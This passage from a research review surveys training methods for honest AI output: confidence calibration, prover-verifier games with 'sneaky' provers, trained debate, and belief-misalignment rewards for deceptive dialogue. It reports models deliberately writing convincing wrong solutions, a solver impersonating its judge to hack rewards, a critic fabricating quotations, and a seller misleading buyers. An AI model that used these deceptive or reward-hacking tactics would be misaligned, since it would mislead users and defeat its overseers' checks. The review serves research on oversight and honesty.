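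ConfTuner, the method that Li and colleagues compared with LACIE, replaces RL with supervised training. After the model answers, the program reads off the model's probability of stating each whole number from 0 to 100 as its confidence. The penalty is the sum of the numbers' Brier scores, each weighted by its probability. Suppose the answer is wrong, and the model has a 70% chance of saying "90%" and a 30% chance of saying "50%". The penalty is 0.7 × 0.9² + 0.3 × 0.5², or about 0.64. Every number contributes to the penalty, so the model can learn about values it would rarely sample.

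After training on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, average ECE over the five test datasets fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.44 to 0.19 for Ministral-8B, but only from 0.38 to 0.29 for Qwen2.5-7B. On HotpotQA itself, Qwen's ECE was still 0.42 after training.

A model that states its confidence well still needs a rule for when to withhold an answer. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared RLCR plus a confidence threshold with training a model to abstain directly. In the direct scheme, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0, and an abstention something in between. Ordinary RL on these rewards could collapse, with Qwen3-1.7B abstaining on every training problem. The researchers avoided this by maximising a weighted sum of the log probability of a right answer and the log probability of avoiding a wrong one. On mathematics problems,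 their 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than RLCR did at any threshold. They changed the objective as well as the task, so the result doesn't show that stating confidence works less well than abstaining directly.

### Scoring agreement with the model's own belief

RLCR and ConfTuner reward calibration, not honesty in the strict sense. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) reward a model mainly for stating the confidence it actually has. They estimate this confidence by sampling several responses to the same question and checking how consistent the responses are. The reward also includes smaller terms for correctness, calibration against the truth, and format.

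Their main addition is to have the model estimate, after writing a response, the share of its sentences whose stated confidence is close to its internal confidence. If a response is more faithful than average, the program multiplies the faithfulness part of its learning signal by 2 − (predicted share − actual share)². A model that predicts 80% when the actual share is 50% gets a factor of 1.91, compared with 2 for a perfect prediction.

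They trained Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen3 on 2,000 factual questions from the PopQA dataset and tested them on ten datasets. The scores below run from 0 to 1, where 1 means that stated and internal confidence agree perfectly.

| Model | Before | RL without self-prediction | RL with self-prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

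GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with prompts designed to help. The trained models' accuracy rose from 31% to 41% for Llama and from 55% to 57% for Qwen. It is less clear why self-prediction helped so much. The factor stays close to 2 unless the prediction is very poor, so some of the gain may come from giving faithfulness more weight relative to the other rewards.

This reward comes closer to rewarding strict honesty than any based only on the ground truth, if consistency is a fair measure of belief. Like Band and colleagues' draft summaries, it can't detect mistakes that the model makes consistently, and the calibration term only partly counteracts that weakness.

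Liu and colleagues then had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, turn the numbers into hedged prose. Human judges preferred this prose to that of an earlier hedging method at least 95% of the time on measures such as naturalness and helpfulness. But the judges only rated the writing and didn't use it to decide which answers to trust.

### What a listener adds, and what it costs

Using a listener mainly makes the reward depend on tone and detail. With direct scoring, a speaker could add "Confidence: 60%" to a paragraph of made-up claims in an authoritative tone and get the same reward as for a careful paragraph with the same label.

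Training a model only on numeric confidence, without a listener, also makes it somewhat better at choosing words like "fairly certain". Li and colleagues asked their trained Llama to express its uncertainty in words, then had GPT-4o estimate the confidence those words implied. Average ECE was 0.15, compared with 0.19 for the untrained model's words and 0.11 for the trained model's percentages. AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.62 before training.

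Direct scoring can also handle long text, though the case for a listener is stronger there. *LoVeC* trains a model to put a confidence from 0 to 10 after every sentence, and applies a log score to each. On biographies, which were not in the training data, Llama-3-8B's calibration error fell from 0.24 to 0.11, and the rank correlation between its sentences' confidence and accuracy rose from 0.01 to 0.69. However, a fact-checking model has to judge every sentence against evidence, while Band and colleagues' reader needs only one question with a known answer per paragraph. The numbers after every sentence also make the text awkward to read.

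Training with a listener can also take more time and data. In Li and colleagues' comparison, LACIE took 26 minutes to train and needed 100,000 sampled responses, while ConfTuner took 4 minutes and needed 2,000. These amounts are small for most developers, and RL without a listener can be far slower, since each training run for *Rewarding Doubt* took seven days on one graphics processor. The listener's mistakes matter more, because the speaker can learn them or exploit them. Direct scoring has loopholes too, but researchers can find them with algebra before training starts because the score is a short formula. They can't do this when the listener is a neural network.

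Direct scoring is the natural choice for a developer whose software uses the model's stated confidence to determine its next step. Training with a listener is worth considering when people will read the answer as prose, especially when its tone may influence them more than a number would.

### No comparison on equal terms

None of these studies compares the two approaches fairly. Li and colleagues' retraining of LACIE comes closest. ConfTuner had the lower average ECE for all three models. When the models had to choose between high, medium and low confidence, ConfTuner's average AUROC was 0.63 to 0.66, while LACIE's was close to chance. But these tests require a confidence label, which suits ConfTuner. A test in which GPT-4o judged free wording would have been fairer to LACIE, but Li and colleagues ran it only on ConfTuner and the untrained model.

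Bani-Harouni and colleagues report a higher AUROC than LACIE on TriviaQA, 0.86 against 0.72, but they copied LACIE's figure from the original paper. LACIE's AUROC was calculated from how readily a listener accepted each answer, whereas theirs was calculated from a stated confidence number. The two papers also used different rules for marking answers correct. *LoVeC* leaves Band and colleagues' method out of its comparison, on the grounds that confidence expressed in ordinary language doesn't suit automated scoring.

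A fair test would train the same model with a listener and by scoring its stated confidence directly, using the same questions. Both versions would answer in ordinary prose, and the test would count how often people accept wrong answers and reject right ones. It should also include a version trained to state its confidence as a number, which another model then rewrites as hedges, as in Liu and colleagues' work. If that version did as well with human readers as the one trained with a listener, there would be little reason to use a listener for short factual questions.

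## Prover-verifier games, which pit a strong speaker against a weaker checker

People can use a stated confidence to decide how far to trust an answer, but it doesn't help them check the answer. Prover-verifier games train a strong speaker to support its answers with reasoning that a weaker listener can check. If the listener can check well enough, it can use the answers without having to trust the speaker.

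The idea comes from complexity theory, where computer scientists study proofs as exchanges between a powerful but untrustworthy prover and a limited verifier. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) turned these exchanges into a way to train neural networks. The speaker always argues that the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes", while the listener learns to give the right answer. Both are therefore rewarded for the same verdict when the right answer is "yes", and for opposite verdicts when it is "no".

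### Completeness and soundness

Suppose the question is whether a number is the product of two smaller ones. For 8,051, the speaker can send "83 × 97", and the listener only has to multiply. For 8,053, which is prime, no pair of numbers will work. If the listener accepts only when the multiplication comes out right, its rule has two properties:

- Completeness: when the answer is "yes", some message convinces the listener.
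- Soundness: when the answer is "no", no message convinces it.

Finding a number's factors can take far more work than multiplying them, so a weak listener can check a strong speaker's answer by multiplying. The check works whatever the speaker's motives, because even a dishonest speaker can't produce two smaller whole numbers that multiply to a prime.

Whether training can find such a rule depends on who commits to a strategy first. Anil and colleagues analysed eight versions of the game, which differ in the order of play and when the players see the question. Every stable outcome is complete and sound only when the listener commits before the speaker and before seeing the question.

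The other versions fail for different reasons. If the speaker commits first, its best strategy is to reveal nothing, since any pattern in its messages would help the listener spot the "no" cases. If the listener sees the question before choosing its rule, it can choose one that gives the right answer to that question and ignores the speaker. If both commit at once, a complete and sound rule is stable, but so is a rule that ignores every message, like that of the driver in Lewis's game who always crosses.

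Anil and colleagues tested the method on two toy tasks. In one, the listener can see only part of a small image, and the speaker tells it where to look for a plus sign of a certain colour. After training, they froze the listener, trained the speaker further, and searched directly for messages that would fool the listener. The listener rejected all or nearly all of the false claims. A listener that had trained with a fully cooperative speaker accepted them all.

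### From yes-or-no questions to written solutions

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). Their speaker writes full solutions to school mathematics problems, and they wanted those solutions to be legible, meaning easy to check. They adapted the definitions of completeness and soundness to such solutions. Completeness requires a helpful speaker that always writes correct solutions, all of which the listener accepts. Soundness requires the listener to reject every wrong solution from any speaker of the same kind, including one trying to deceive it.

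They prove a theorem about a Stackelberg game, in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, anticipating that the other will respond as well as it can. If the listener leads, an outcome is stable exactly when completeness and soundness hold. If some wrong solution could fool the listener, the outcome wouldn't be stable, because a deceptive speaker would gain by switching to that solution. It also wouldn't be stable if the helpful speaker were writing wrong solutions, because that speaker would gain by switching to right ones.

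Several of the theorem's assumptions fail in practice. It assumes the speaker can write any solution, but a language model samples from a limited range. It also assumes that some listener can judge every solution correctly, which a small model can't do. Training may not reach the stable outcome either. A true leader would anticipate the speaker's next trick, but a trained listener learns only from tricks that earlier speakers have used. The theorem describes a good target for training, but only experiments can show how close training gets to it.

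### A round of training

Kirchner and colleagues used problems from GSM8K and about 100,000 similar ones that they generated with ChatGPT. They divided the problems between the two players so that both never trained on the same one. The speaker and the listener were large and small models from the GPT-4 family. Each round has four steps:

1. Collect solutions from the original speaker and from the speakers of earlier rounds, half of them right and half wrong.
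2. Train a fresh copy of the listener to score right solutions above wrong ones.
3. Freeze the listener and train a fresh copy of the speaker by RL. For each problem, the prompt gives the speaker either a helpful role, in which it should be right and convincing, or a sneaky role, in which it should be wrong and convincing.
4. Stop when the sneaky role's wrong solutions convince the listener as well as the helpful role's right ones do, add the new solutions to the collection, and start again.

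Only the collection of solutions carries over between rounds. Because it includes the latest tricks, the next speaker has to find new ones. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), gives an example. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In round 1, the sneaky speaker reasons correctly until it writes that 9 × 5 is 36. In round 3, it multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three, which makes the father 75. The arithmetic is all correct, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the mistake.

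Both roles share the same weights, so the finished model has also been trained to deceive, and a prompt can make it do so. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that this sharing is why the helpful role's accuracy fell towards the end of each round.

### Three rewards for the speaker

Kirchner and colleagues tried three rewards. In the made-up example below, the speaker writes four solutions to one problem, and the listener's scores for them average zero. In cells with two numbers, the first is the reward in the helpful role and the second is for the sneaky role.

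| Solution | Listener's score | Signed reward | Gated reward | Convincing-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, convincing | 1.0 | 1.0, −1.0 | 1.0, −2.0 | 1.0 |
| Wrong, convincing | 0.6 | −0.6, 0.6 | −2.0, 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Right, unconvincing | −0.6 | −1.0, −1.0 | −0.6, −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Wrong, unconvincing | −1.0 | −1.0, −1.0 | −2.0, −1.0 | −1.0 |

The signed reward is −1 for any solution that scores below average. For other solutions, it is the score if the solution fits the role and the negative of the score if it doesn't. The gated reward is the score if the solution fits the role and −2 otherwise. The convincing-only reward is the listener's score, and this version has no roles.

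The gated reward comes closer to meeting the theorem's assumption that any solution that fits the role earns more than any that doesn't. The signed reward violates this assumption because a helpful speaker loses more for a right but unconvincing solution than for a wrong but convincing one. Yet the signed reward worked better. Under the gated reward, the helpful and sneaky roles seem to have quickly settled into different styles, so the listener could recognise the style without learning to find mistakes.

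A test with a very small model supports this explanation. The model classified solutions by which role had written them. Under the signed reward, its AUROC was close to 1 at the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5, no better than guessing, throughout the last round. Under the gated reward, it could distinguish the roles throughout training.

The researchers trained each speaker with the convincing-only reward until fewer than 20% of its answers were right, then retrained the listener on its solutions. Over several rounds, speakers generally took longer to reach that point, so the listener became harder to fool. But its resistance to the other two kinds of attack improved only sometimes, and the researchers found no good evidence that people could judge the solutions more easily.

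Even the signed reward doesn't teach the speaker to express doubt. If a solution has probability *p* of being right and scores *v* above the average, its expected reward in the helpful role is (2*p* − 1) × *v*. With *p* = 0.3, that is −0.4 when *v* is 1 and −0.04 when *v* is 0.1, while a below-average score always gives a reward of −1. When its solution is probably wrong, a helpful speaker therefore gets the highest expected reward by being slightly more convincing than average, and the lowest by making doubt obvious, whereas LACIE favours obvious doubt about a wrong answer.

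### How small the listener can be

The researchers compared listeners by how much computing power had gone into their initial training, relative to the speaker's.

| Listener's compute relative to the speaker's | Result |
|---|---|
| One ten-thousandth | Unstable training, weak and garbled solutions |
| From a thousandth to about a sixtieth | Helpful speaker improves, listener becomes harder to fool |
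| Equal | Accurate speaker, poor legibility, listener doesn't become harder to fool |

With the smallest listener, one speaker filled its answer to the problem about Shawna's father with phrases about "useful notations" and concluded that somebody had paid 385 dollars. A listener that weak may be unable to check solutions at all. When the speaker and listener are the same size, the speaker may be able to predict the listener's mistakes more easily. Kirchner and colleagues offer both explanations tentatively because they did not tune the training settings for each size.

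To test the listeners, the researchers trained new speakers purely to deceive, using each of the three rewards. These speakers took longer to fool listeners from later rounds. After the first round, none fooled listeners with a hundredth of the speaker's compute within 8,000 training steps. Against listeners with a thousandth, two of the three attacks kept working until the last of the five rounds. The attacks are a small sample of what a determined speaker could try, so they show improvement but do not establish soundness.

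### People with 45 seconds to judge

A speaker trained for correctness alone became much more accurate, but it started solving each problem in several ways, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answers were right.

They then asked 75 contractors to judge solutions from the original speaker, the correctness-trained speaker and the helpful speaker from each round. The contractors had 45 seconds per solution and couldn't use a calculator or scratch paper. The researchers excluded four people who did no better than chance and collected nearly 16,000 judgements. According to OpenAI's summary, people made almost twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. People became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful speaker's solutions over the rounds. By the end, they judged them about as well as the original speaker's, although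 the helpful speaker solved many more problems.

This is good evidence that training against a small model can help people who played no part in the training. But the wrong solutions were the helpful speaker's own mistakes, so the study doesn't show whether people would catch deliberate deception.

The evidence on deception comes from an earlier pilot, which the researchers describe as potentially flawed. Ten people judged the sneaky speaker's solutions, with a minute for each. Their accuracy fell in later rounds, which would suggest that tricks that fool a small model increasingly fool people too. However, they saw the rounds in order over about a month, so they may have improved with practice or grown tired, and tiredness alone could explain the fall. The paper's abstract still presents the fall in accuracy as a main result. The human test of the convincing-only reward comes from the same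 pilot.

### The legibility tax

The helpful speaker gained only about half as much accuracy as a speaker trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports the two speakers' accuracy as about 60% and 80%, respectively.

This tax arises partly because the speaker uses the same text to work out an answer and to give the listener an explanation to check. Repeated attempts and odd shortcuts may help the speaker find the answer but make the explanation harder to check. Kirchner and colleagues therefore think their figure may overstate the real conflict between accuracy and legibility. They suggest having one model solve the problem and another turn its working into a clear explanation. They also note that they could have stopped the correctness training earlier,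 when solutions were less accurate but more legible, though they know of no principled way to choose that point.

Kim and Lee tried this separation by first training a solver for correctness alone and then freezing it. A second model, the translator, reads the solver's working and writes an explanation for the listener. In its faithful role, the translator has to keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it receives the correct answer and has to argue for a different one.

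They also change the definition of completeness, so that the listener has to accept the speaker's solution only when it is correct. Under the earlier definition, a speaker that made a single mistake could not count as checkable, even if the listener caught it. With this change, they prove a similar theorem for their game, in which the translator always keeps the solver's answer.

The solver and translator were versions of Llama-2-7B, and the listener was Qwen2-1.5B. The table gives accuracy on 1,024 school mathematics problems.

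| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver, trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. But the comparison with the ordinary game exaggerates the benefit. The speaker in that game could not work privately before writing its solution, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another reason for its low score. Their version of the game also differed from OpenAI's in its models, training algorithm and prompts.

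More importantly, Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the explanations easier to check, and their own example gives some reason to doubt it. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator gives yesterday's 42, calculates 3 × 42 = 126 for today, and then answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator shows almost the same two steps and answers 126. A reader has to do the addition themselves to tell which answer is right. The listener may have learned to do such sums itself, so the translator would have had little reason to show them.

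"Faithful" here means only that the translator keeps the solver's answer. A faithful explanation can give reasons that had nothing to do with how the solver reached that answer. If the answer is wrong, the explanation will still be written to support it.

### Whether weaker models can follow stronger ones

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) measured legibility without any special training. They collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They cut each piece off at many points and had two small models continue from each cut. They scored reasoning as more legible the more often the small models reached the right answer, averaged over all the cuts.

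More accurate models tended to be less legible, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81%, but ranked eleventh of the 12 models for legibility. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were clear exceptions. They tied for third in accuracy and ranked first and third, respectively, for legibility, but they wrote much more. Longer reasoning was generally easier to continue, but adjusting for length barely changed the correlation between accuracy and legibility.

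The researchers then planted errors in some pieces of reasoning and had small models, acting as monitors, judge whether each piece was correct. On mathematics, the more legible a model's reasoning was by the first test, the more often the monitor was right when it reported an error. For one monitor, the rank correlation was 0.90, or 0.84 after adjusting for length. On the logic puzzles, legible reasoning led to fewer false alarms but didn't help the monitor catch more errors. On the science questions, no benefit remained after adjusting for length.

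Roytburg and colleagues attribute the science result to facts that the small monitors didn't know. That would be a serious limit for prover-verifier games too. A listener can check each step of a calculation, but it can't confirm that the Suez Canal opened in 1869 from the speaker's reasoning alone, however clear. For such claims, people still need calibrated confidence or an outside source. The study is also correlational and didn't test human readers, so it doesn't show that training for this kind of legibility would improve monitoring.

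West, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Tandem Training for Language Models*, train a speaker by having its listener, a frozen weaker model, help write the solution. A coin toss decides which of the two writes each unit of text, such as a word or sentence. The speaker earns a reward only if the shared solution reaches the right answer, so it has to write in a way that the weaker model can continue.

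In one test, the speaker had learned a special notation for arithmetic that the weaker model didn't use. The share of its solutions with this notation fell from 99% to zero within 20 training updates. When the two models started out in different languages, the speaker also switched to the weaker model's language. The speaker's accuracy stayed above the weaker model's 24%, but it had been 39% before training, so the legibility tax could still be considerable.

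*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports a smaller drop in performance when a strong model works with a weak one. In its tests, the two models took turns writing the steps of a solution. When a problem counted as solved if any of four attempts was right, the pair kept 99.8% of the strong model's solo score after tandem training, compared with 94.3% after ordinary RL. The paper also points out that if training allowed a handover only at the end of a sentence or paragraph, the strong model could keep control by never ending one.

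### Debate, in which an opponent answers back

In Kirchner and colleagues' game, the listener sees one solution at a time and learns about tricks only between rounds. In a debate, an opponent can point out a trick before the listener decides. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether hearing both sides helps. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with no training for debate, argued for opposing statements about little-known science and technology. Before a debate, people chose the correct statement only 41.3% of the time, because the researchers arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief about the topic. Afterwards they chose correctly 57.6% of the time, a real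 but modest gain, since guessing would score 50%. When a single adviser argued for one side, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change.

Results with AI listeners were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop could be chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain some of this variation. It found that on coding and logic tasks, a critic helped only if it was better at recognising correct answers than the listener was alone. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening verdict, and further replies made no difference.

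When debaters are trained, they learn what persuades the listener. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained one Gemini model both to solve hard mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker, frozen model read each exchange and voted eight times on whether the answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. Unlike Kirchner and colleagues' rewards, these did not use the ground truth.

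| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Listener's votes, no critic | 72.6% |
| Listener's votes, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Ground truth | 77.3% |

The critic's effect on peak accuracy matters less than its effect later in training. Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the listener, and its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. By the time training was 30% complete, it was impersonating the listener or the critic inside its own solution in about 90% of cases. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, and the listener's verdicts stayed correct for much longer. This helps when nobody has the correct answers, because developers then can't tell when to stop training.

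Some of this stability may come from slower learning, since the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate and spent only half of each batch on training the solver. That wouldn't obviously explain the higher peak, though. Using an untrained critic worked no better than using none, which suggests the critic has to learn alongside the solver.

The critic didn't become honest. One prompt told it to put the truth first and confirm correct solutions, but its reward rose only when the solver lost. Late in training, it rarely conceded and behaved like a critic prompted to attack. Without a length limit, it won almost every debate by writing long critiques, so the researchers capped critiques at 50 to 150 words. When they made the listener weaker, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply made the weakened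 listener's verdicts more reliable. Elasky and colleagues found no such benefit from replies, but they didn't train their debaters.

Kenton and colleagues describe a similar study by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which debate training made the solver more accurate while the critic increasingly exploited the listener with spurious objections. They suggest that the easier problems in that study left the models little to learn. They also accept that an unrestrained critic will probably learn to exploit the listener.

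In a further experiment, they used the ground truth to reward a critic for bringing the listener to the correct verdict, whichever side that favoured. The critic improved only slowly. When they instead rewarded the same model for judging the solutions itself, it learned to do so accurately. So the model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but learning to convince the listener was much harder, perhaps because the listener's votes were noisy or because the listener rarely changed its verdict.

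## Rewarding a speaker for leaving the listener with true beliefs

A debate ends in a verdict on one answer, but people usually leave a conversation with several new beliefs, including some that nobody stated. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) counts a conversation as deceptive to the extent that it moves the listener's beliefs away from the facts. This measure, called belief misalignment, is also used as a reward. Like Band and colleagues' reward for reader forecasts, it depends on what the listener ends up believing, but here the speaker knows the facts and may have a reason to hide them.

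### Sellers and nutritionists

In the house-showing task, a model playing a seller tries to persuade another model, playing a buyer, to visit a house. Five facts matter: whether the house is big, and whether it has a garage, a quiet neighbourhood, a basement and a backyard. The researchers vary the buyer's wishes across all 32 combinations, and the house never matches them completely. In each of up to ten turns, the seller can state, misstate or leave out any of the facts.

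In the nutrition task, a nutritionist tries to persuade a reluctant patient to adopt habits that raise energy levels. According to the task's list of facts, protein, exercise and water help, while herbal tea and cutting out all carbohydrates don't. A lie here might be well meant. Two further tasks involve a charity worker asking for a donation and two players bargaining over books, hats and balls. (The opposite reward, for shifting the listener's belief in a chosen direction, increased fabrication on the house and nutrition tasks in Wei, Desai and colleagues' *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026).)

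### Scoring the change in beliefs

For each fact, the program takes the gap between the listener's belief and the truth, written as 1 or 0. The sum of these gaps is the listener's distance from the facts. The score is then

belief misalignment = (distance after − distance before) ÷ number of the speaker's messages.

A positive score means the conversation misled the listener overall. Suppose a buyer who believes whatever she hears starts with a belief of 0.5 about each of the five features, so her distance is 2.5. The house has a garage and a basement but no backyard.

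| Seller's three messages | False statements | Distance after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth about the garage, basement and backyard | 0 | 1.0 | −0.50 |
| The truth about the garage and basement, nothing about the backyard | 0 | 1.5 | −0.33 |
| The same two truths, and a hint that makes her assume a backyard | 0 | 2.0 | −0.17 |
| The same two truths, and a lie about the backyard | 1 | 2.0 | −0.17 |
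| No information at all | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |

Counting false statements can't distinguish the misleading hint from full disclosure. Belief misalignment gives the hint the same score as the lie, because both leave the buyer with the same false belief. In one of Abdulhai and colleagues' sample conversations, a customer asks whether a laptop has a touchscreen, and the agent praises its "vibrant, responsive panel". By the end, the customer wrongly believes that the laptop has a touchscreen, a light case and a long battery life. A judge model that assessed each message separately found no deception.

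But the lie in the table still gets a better score than saying nothing, because the truths around it outweigh it. Every fact counts equally, even if the buyer cares only about the backyard. The measure is therefore poor at detecting lies in a finished conversation. It works better as a training reward, since replacing the lie with the truth improves the score by 0.33. If the seller also gets a reward for the visit, however, lying may still bring a higher total reward.

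Dividing by the number of messages has odd effects too. A seller who reveals all five facts in five messages scores −0.5, the same as one who reveals a single fact and stops. A seller who reveals all five in one message scores −2.5.

If the seller were unsure of the facts, the measure would teach it to overclaim, like the plain-probability reward in the canal example. Squaring the gaps would fix this. The seller in these tasks knows the facts, so the problem doesn't arise, but for the same reason the tasks can't show whether a speaker learns to express doubt.

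### Agreement with human ratings

Twenty annotators rated how deceptive the speaker was in 60 dialogues, 15 from each task. Abdulhai and colleagues compared the ratings with five automatic measures.

| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | 0.79 |
| How far beliefs moved, in any direction | 0.74 |
| Share of messages a judge model calls deceptive | 0.67 |
| Share of messages a judge model calls false | 0.61 |
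| Judge model's rating of deceptiveness, from 1 to 5 | 0.58 |

If we treat the dialogues as independent, a 95% confidence interval for the top figure runs from about 0.67 to 0.87, so its lead over the second measure could be due to chance. The second measure doesn't use the truth, so it gives a seller who corrects a buyer's mistakes the same score as one who creates them. Its strong performance suggests that the annotators were partly responding to how much influence the speaker had.

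As another check, the researchers told models to lie or to be honest. On the house task, telling them to lie raised the scores of only three of the eight models, while telling them to be honest raised five, though some of these changes were tiny. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 0.68 with no instruction, 0.47 when told to lie and 0.75 when told to be honest. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that safety training made some models resist the instruction to lie, and that models told to be honest may have overcorrected. A simpler explanation is that the score doesn't track lying very well on this task, which is the one they used for training.

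### Training the seller

They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate about 9,700 examples from house-showing dialogues, then trained it further with several kinds of reward training. PPO and REINFORCE are standard RL algorithms, and KTO learns from outputs marked as good or bad. The table shows results on held-out dialogues, with belief misalignment rescaled from 0 to 1.

| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
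|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation of all dialogues | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Imitation of filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, task reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, belief misalignment only | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| KTO, both | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| REINFORCE, belief misalignment only | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| PPO, belief misalignment only | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The paper's headline result is the fall from 0.49 to 0.11, a 77.6% reduction in deception. (The conference listing for *Deception in Dialogue* gives the same figure but appears to be the same study under a new title.) The percentage means little, because it depends on where zero falls on the rescaled measure. Raw scores on this task run from about −1 to 0.5. If the rescaling is linear between those values, a conversation that leaves the buyer's accuracy unchanged scores 0.67. Even the instruction-tuned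 seller, at 0.49, would then leave buyers better informed on average than before. PPO training would make the seller much more informative, but the 77.6% reduction wouldn't mean that it told 78% fewer lies.

The task reward fell by a quarter, though Abdulhai and colleagues say that task performance did not suffer significantly. An honest seller should lose some visits, since a buyer who insists on a backyard has no reason to see a house without one. But the reward fell just as far when KTO trained a seller for the task reward alone. The reward training itself may have made the sellers worse, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from honesty. Imitating filtered dialogues reduced belief misalignment to 0.25 and barely lowered the task reward, which makes it the better choice if visits matter.

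### Weaknesses in the test

The PPO-trained seller's low score is weak evidence of honesty because the same measure served as its reward. Nobody tested the trained seller on people. The measure's correlation with human ratings came from dialogues by models that had not been trained on it, and that correlation might not hold once a speaker learns to exploit the measure.

The reward was exploitable because a language model estimates the listener's beliefs and sometimes makes mistakes. In one sample nutrition dialogue, the patient starts by saying they want more protein but don't want to try several other methods. After one reply, about protein, the estimated beliefs about what works are identical to the patient's preferences. The model apparently confused what the patient wants with what the patient thinks is true.

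A sample charity dialogue has a similar problem. Abdulhai and colleagues use it to show that their measure catches omissions, because the worker never admits that the charity lacks a large team and hasn't yet helped 100 children. But the donor's estimated beliefs already contained both errors at the start, so leaving them uncorrected adds nothing to the score. The whole positive score comes from the last step, when the model adds two new errors to the donor's estimated beliefs. One is that the donor no longer believes a community kitchen is planned, although most of the conversation was about it and the donor has just decided to give $1.50.

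The listener in the formal model is also naive, treating every stated fact as very probably true and drawing no conclusion from silence. A real buyer may distrust the seller, or take the seller's silence about a backyard as a sign that there isn't one. Real buyers also infer one feature of a house from another. Abdulhai and colleagues describe a buyer who is truthfully told that a house has many bathrooms and wrongly infers that it has many bedrooms. Conversely, a buyer who is falsely told that a small house is big could correctly guess that it has many bedrooms, and a reward for accurate beliefs could then favour the lie. The researchers left such inferences out of their tasks.

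Finally, the speaker learned only one task. The paper lists one set of true features for the house, though a sample dialogue uses a different set. If most of the training dialogues described the same house, the seller could have lowered its score by memorising five facts instead of learning to report whatever facts it was given.

### Simulated listeners and real people

Later studies give more reason to doubt simulated beliefs. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) recorded people's beliefs after every message from GPT-5 and compared several simulated listeners. Ordinary language models playing the listener were too easily persuaded by a speaker that only repeated that a claim was true or false. In one case, GPT-5's arguments against a claim left a listener's belief almost unchanged at 0.03, while repeating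 that the claim was false raised it to 0.92. A speaker trained with such a listener might learn to make claims without giving reasons, even if it is rewarded only for leaving the listener with true beliefs.

Moore and colleagues found that a simulated listener behaved more realistically when it stored its beliefs as connected probabilities and updated them by rule. A judge model rated its conversations 81 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80 for real people and 65 for an ordinary simulated listener. However, the three kinds of simulated listener they tested predicted particular people's beliefs about equally well.

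The starting belief also matters because belief misalignment is a change from it. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, had six models predict how 391 people in the UK would change their views after reading Reddit comments. When the models knew each person's actual starting view, five of the six did not consistently err in one direction, though some made much larger individual errors than others. Pohl and colleagues conclude that the simulations are unreliable without realistic starting views.

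### Learning from people's decisions

One solution is to fit the simulated listener to people. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) do this in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* for the task of judging whether a person or an AI wrote a short post. The speaker lists features to look for, such as "neatly balanced emotional contrasts", and leaves the verdict to the person.

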